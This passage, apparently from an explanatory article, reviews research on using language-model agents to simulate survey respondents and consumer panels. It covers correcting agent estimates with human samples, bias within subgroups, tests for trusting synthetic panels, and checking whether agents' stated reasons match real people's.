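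Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) got similar results in *Beyond the Mean* with a South Korean survey about COVID-19. They used 74 respondents to correct simulations of the other 1,392. On a scale from 1 to 4, people rated the accuracy of false claims at 2.04 on average. Four prompted simulations gave averages from 1.77 to 2.06 before correction and 2.11 or 2.12 after it. The correction helped the worst simulation but made the two closest ones slightly less accurate. The corrected results were nearly the same for all four simulations, which suggests that the 74 respondents' answers largely determined them.

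Better models could increase the gains, but only up to a point, because people are inconsistent. When people repeated Park's economic games, their choices had a correlation of 0.44 with their earlier ones. An agent that predicted choices as well as those earlier choices did would add only 24 per cent to the effective sample.

The correction would also work with predictions from a conventional statistical model instead of a language model. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) proposes a measure that is useful for choosing between them, called the equivalent sample size. It is the number of human cases a conventional algorithm would need to learn from to predict as well as the language model. A researcher who already has more cases than that would probably gain more from the conventional predictions.

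### What the correction assumes

The correction is valid however inaccurate the agents are, provided that the human sample and the agents' profiles represent the same population or the researcher knows how to reweight them. The human sample must also be large enough to give a stable estimate of the agents' error. Even then, the method is right on average over many samples, and an unlucky sample can still give a misleading result.

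The model must not be trained on the sample's answers. After Choi and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the 74 respondents' answers, it tended to reproduce them, leaving hardly any difference between humans and agents to measure. The model's average for false claims was 1.57 before correction and 1.58 afterwards, still far from the human average of 2.04.

Researchers can also correct the treatment and control groups of a simulated experiment separately, using data from the people in each group. An exaggerated treatment effect among agents then doesn't bias the result. Van Loon and Kanopka study this way of using predictions without replacing human participants in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*. Their software package, *mixedsubjects* (2026), offers seven such estimators and helps researchers divide a budget between people and agents.

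### A corrected total can make groups worse

In this invented example, agents exaggerate men's ratings more than women's. The correction subtracts the average error of 8 points from everyone.

| | Women | Men | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 52 | 48 | 50 |
| Agents | 54 | 62 | 58 |
| Agents after correction | 46 | 54 | 50 |

The overall average is now exactly right, but the error for women has grown from 2 points to 6. Women's ratings are 4 points higher than men's among people but 8 points lower among agents, and the correction doesn't change that gap because it subtracts the same number from both groups.

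This also happens with real data. In Krsteski's study, correcting the estimate for the whole population increased the error for women by 58.5 per cent but reduced it for non-Hispanic White people by 44.7 per cent.

Correcting each group separately would fix this, but it requires enough people in each group. If 100 respondents are divided evenly among seven political groups, each group has about 14. With a standard deviation of 30 points, the margin of error for a group's average would be about 16 points either way.

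Agents also help less with group comparisons than their overall correlation with human answers suggests, because only the correlation within each group matters. Agents that reproduce a stereotype about Democrats and Republicans may predict answers fairly well across the whole population, but they don't improve an estimate for Democrats if they can't predict how Democrats differ from one another.

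Correcting averages also leaves the relationships between answers unchanged. Choi and colleagues therefore check three things separately: the distribution of answers, how strongly people's characteristics predict them, and whether each agent resembles the person it simulates. Their best simulation, a fine-tuned model, got the direction of the relationship right for 11 of the 12 characteristics used to predict how well people tell true claims from false ones. But on average, the relationships were 1.28 times as strong in the simulation as among people.

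### When to give up on a consumer panel

Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, give companies that simulate their customers a procedure for dealing with these problems. The procedure separates two kinds of error, the wrong "who" and the wrong "what". A panel has the wrong "who" if, for example, it contains too many young city dwellers. Reweighting can fix this if there are enough agents of the other kinds, but it can't fix the wrong "what", as when agents playing young city dwellers are keener to buy than real ones are.

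The procedure uses three tests to reach a verdict of "trust", "correct" or "walk away":

| Test | Continue | Caution | Walk away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap: share of the panel's effective sample that remains after reweighting it to match the customers | Above 10% | 1–10% | Below 1% |
| Stability: lowest correlation between different models' rankings of customer groups | Above 0.80 | 0.50–0.80 | Below 0.50 |
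| Calibration: how much people's answers rise when their agents' answers rise by one point, within each group | 0.5 to 1.5 | Outside that range | Falls instead of rising |

A company can reject a simulated panel by checking overlap and stability, which doesn't require new human answers. But it needs human answers to the question it cares about before it can trust the panel.

Agreement between models doesn't rule out exaggeration. Tigre and Souto tested three models against the American National Election Studies, in which Democrats rated the Democratic Party 52 points higher than Republicans did. The gap was 71 points with GPT-3.5, 51 with GPT-4 and 30 with the open model Falcon-40B. All three models ranked Democrats, independents and Republicans in the same order, so they got a perfect stability score, even though GPT-3.5 exaggerated the gap and Falcon understated it. Tigre and Souto acknowledge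 that three groups are too few for a strong test, and that agreement about the order doesn't validate the ratings.

The calibration test can also miss an error in the average level. Its slope, which equals the best weight λ in the correction, doesn't depend on that level, so it could be a perfect 1 even if every agent's value were 20 points too high.

The thresholds also seem unsettled. In the paper's worked example, a slope of 0.48 leads to "walk away", but in its test on digital twins shopping for groceries, lower slopes of 0.21 to 0.28 for high-income customers lead to "correct". The second result is hard to reconcile with the full-sample slopes, which were at least 0.87 for every income group.

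A verdict of "correct" doesn't mean that correction is possible. The company needs a complete list of the people it invited to a survey, with each person's characteristics and simulated answer, and a record of who replied. Tigre and Souto use this list to estimate how likely each person was to reply and to adjust for those who didn't. The procedure refuses to correct in these cases:

- **The company has no such list.** A ready-made panel of 200 customers fails here if nobody recorded who declined to join.
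- **Replying probably depended on the answer itself**, even among people with the same recorded characteristics. This happens if dissatisfied customers ignored the survey.
- **Some people had almost no chance of replying.** In the tests, the cut-off was an estimated probability of 0.001.

Tigre and Souto tested the correction by hiding some of the real answers in two datasets and trying to recover the averages, 12,000 times in all. The corrected averages were very accurate when the chance of replying depended only on recorded information. But when it depended on the hidden answer, the party ratings were off by more than 5 points, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value at most 4 per cent of the time.

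The automatic check on reply probabilities blocked 99 of the 12,000 estimates. In 4,000 of the estimates, replying depended on the hidden answer. The check blocked 84 of these and let through 3,916, nearly all of which were wrong. Recorded data can't reliably reveal this problem, so somebody has to judge whether the people who didn't reply differ from those who did.

An earlier version of Tigre and Souto's correction had an algebraic mistake that cancelled out the estimate of the agents' error. The correction still appeared to work because most of the resulting estimate came from the human answers.

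### The right behaviour for the wrong reasons

A simulation can match what people do and still lead to the wrong remedy. *What People Almost Did* (Kim and Boggust, 2026) gives the example of a teenager who drafts a post about a bad day, worries that two friends will share screenshots, and deletes it. Another teenager never considers posting. The platform's records are the same for both, but a smaller audience might lead the first teenager to post and would make no difference to the other.

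Kim and Boggust therefore propose a standard called representational adequacy, which a simulation meets if its agents' reasons match those that members of the population would give in the same situation. For each decision, researchers would save the situation, the agent's written reasoning and the action, then compare them with people's own accounts and earlier research. They would also check who has which reason, since a simulation could have the right number of silent teenagers but attribute the fear of screenshots to the wrong ones.

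A simulation that is adequate for one claim can be useless for another. For example, a model of teenagers' fear of screenshots may provide no evidence about why some teenagers can't stop scrolling.

A model's written reasoning is uncertain evidence because it may have little to do with how the model produced the action. Kim and Boggust treat whether it does as a separate question, which means an agent could give the same reasons as a teenager and still react unrealistically to a new privacy setting. People's accounts of their own actions are also imperfect, because people don't always know why they did something and may prefer to give a respectable reason.

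Kim and Boggust leave open how to measure adequacy, but suggest editing one reason in the agent's text to see whether the action changes. If the agent still deletes the draft after researchers remove the worry about screenshots, that worry probably wasn't the cause. Researchers could also change the situation for both agents and people, for example by taking the two friends out of the audience, and compare how many more teenagers post in each group. This would test the reason without relying on anybody's explanation of it.
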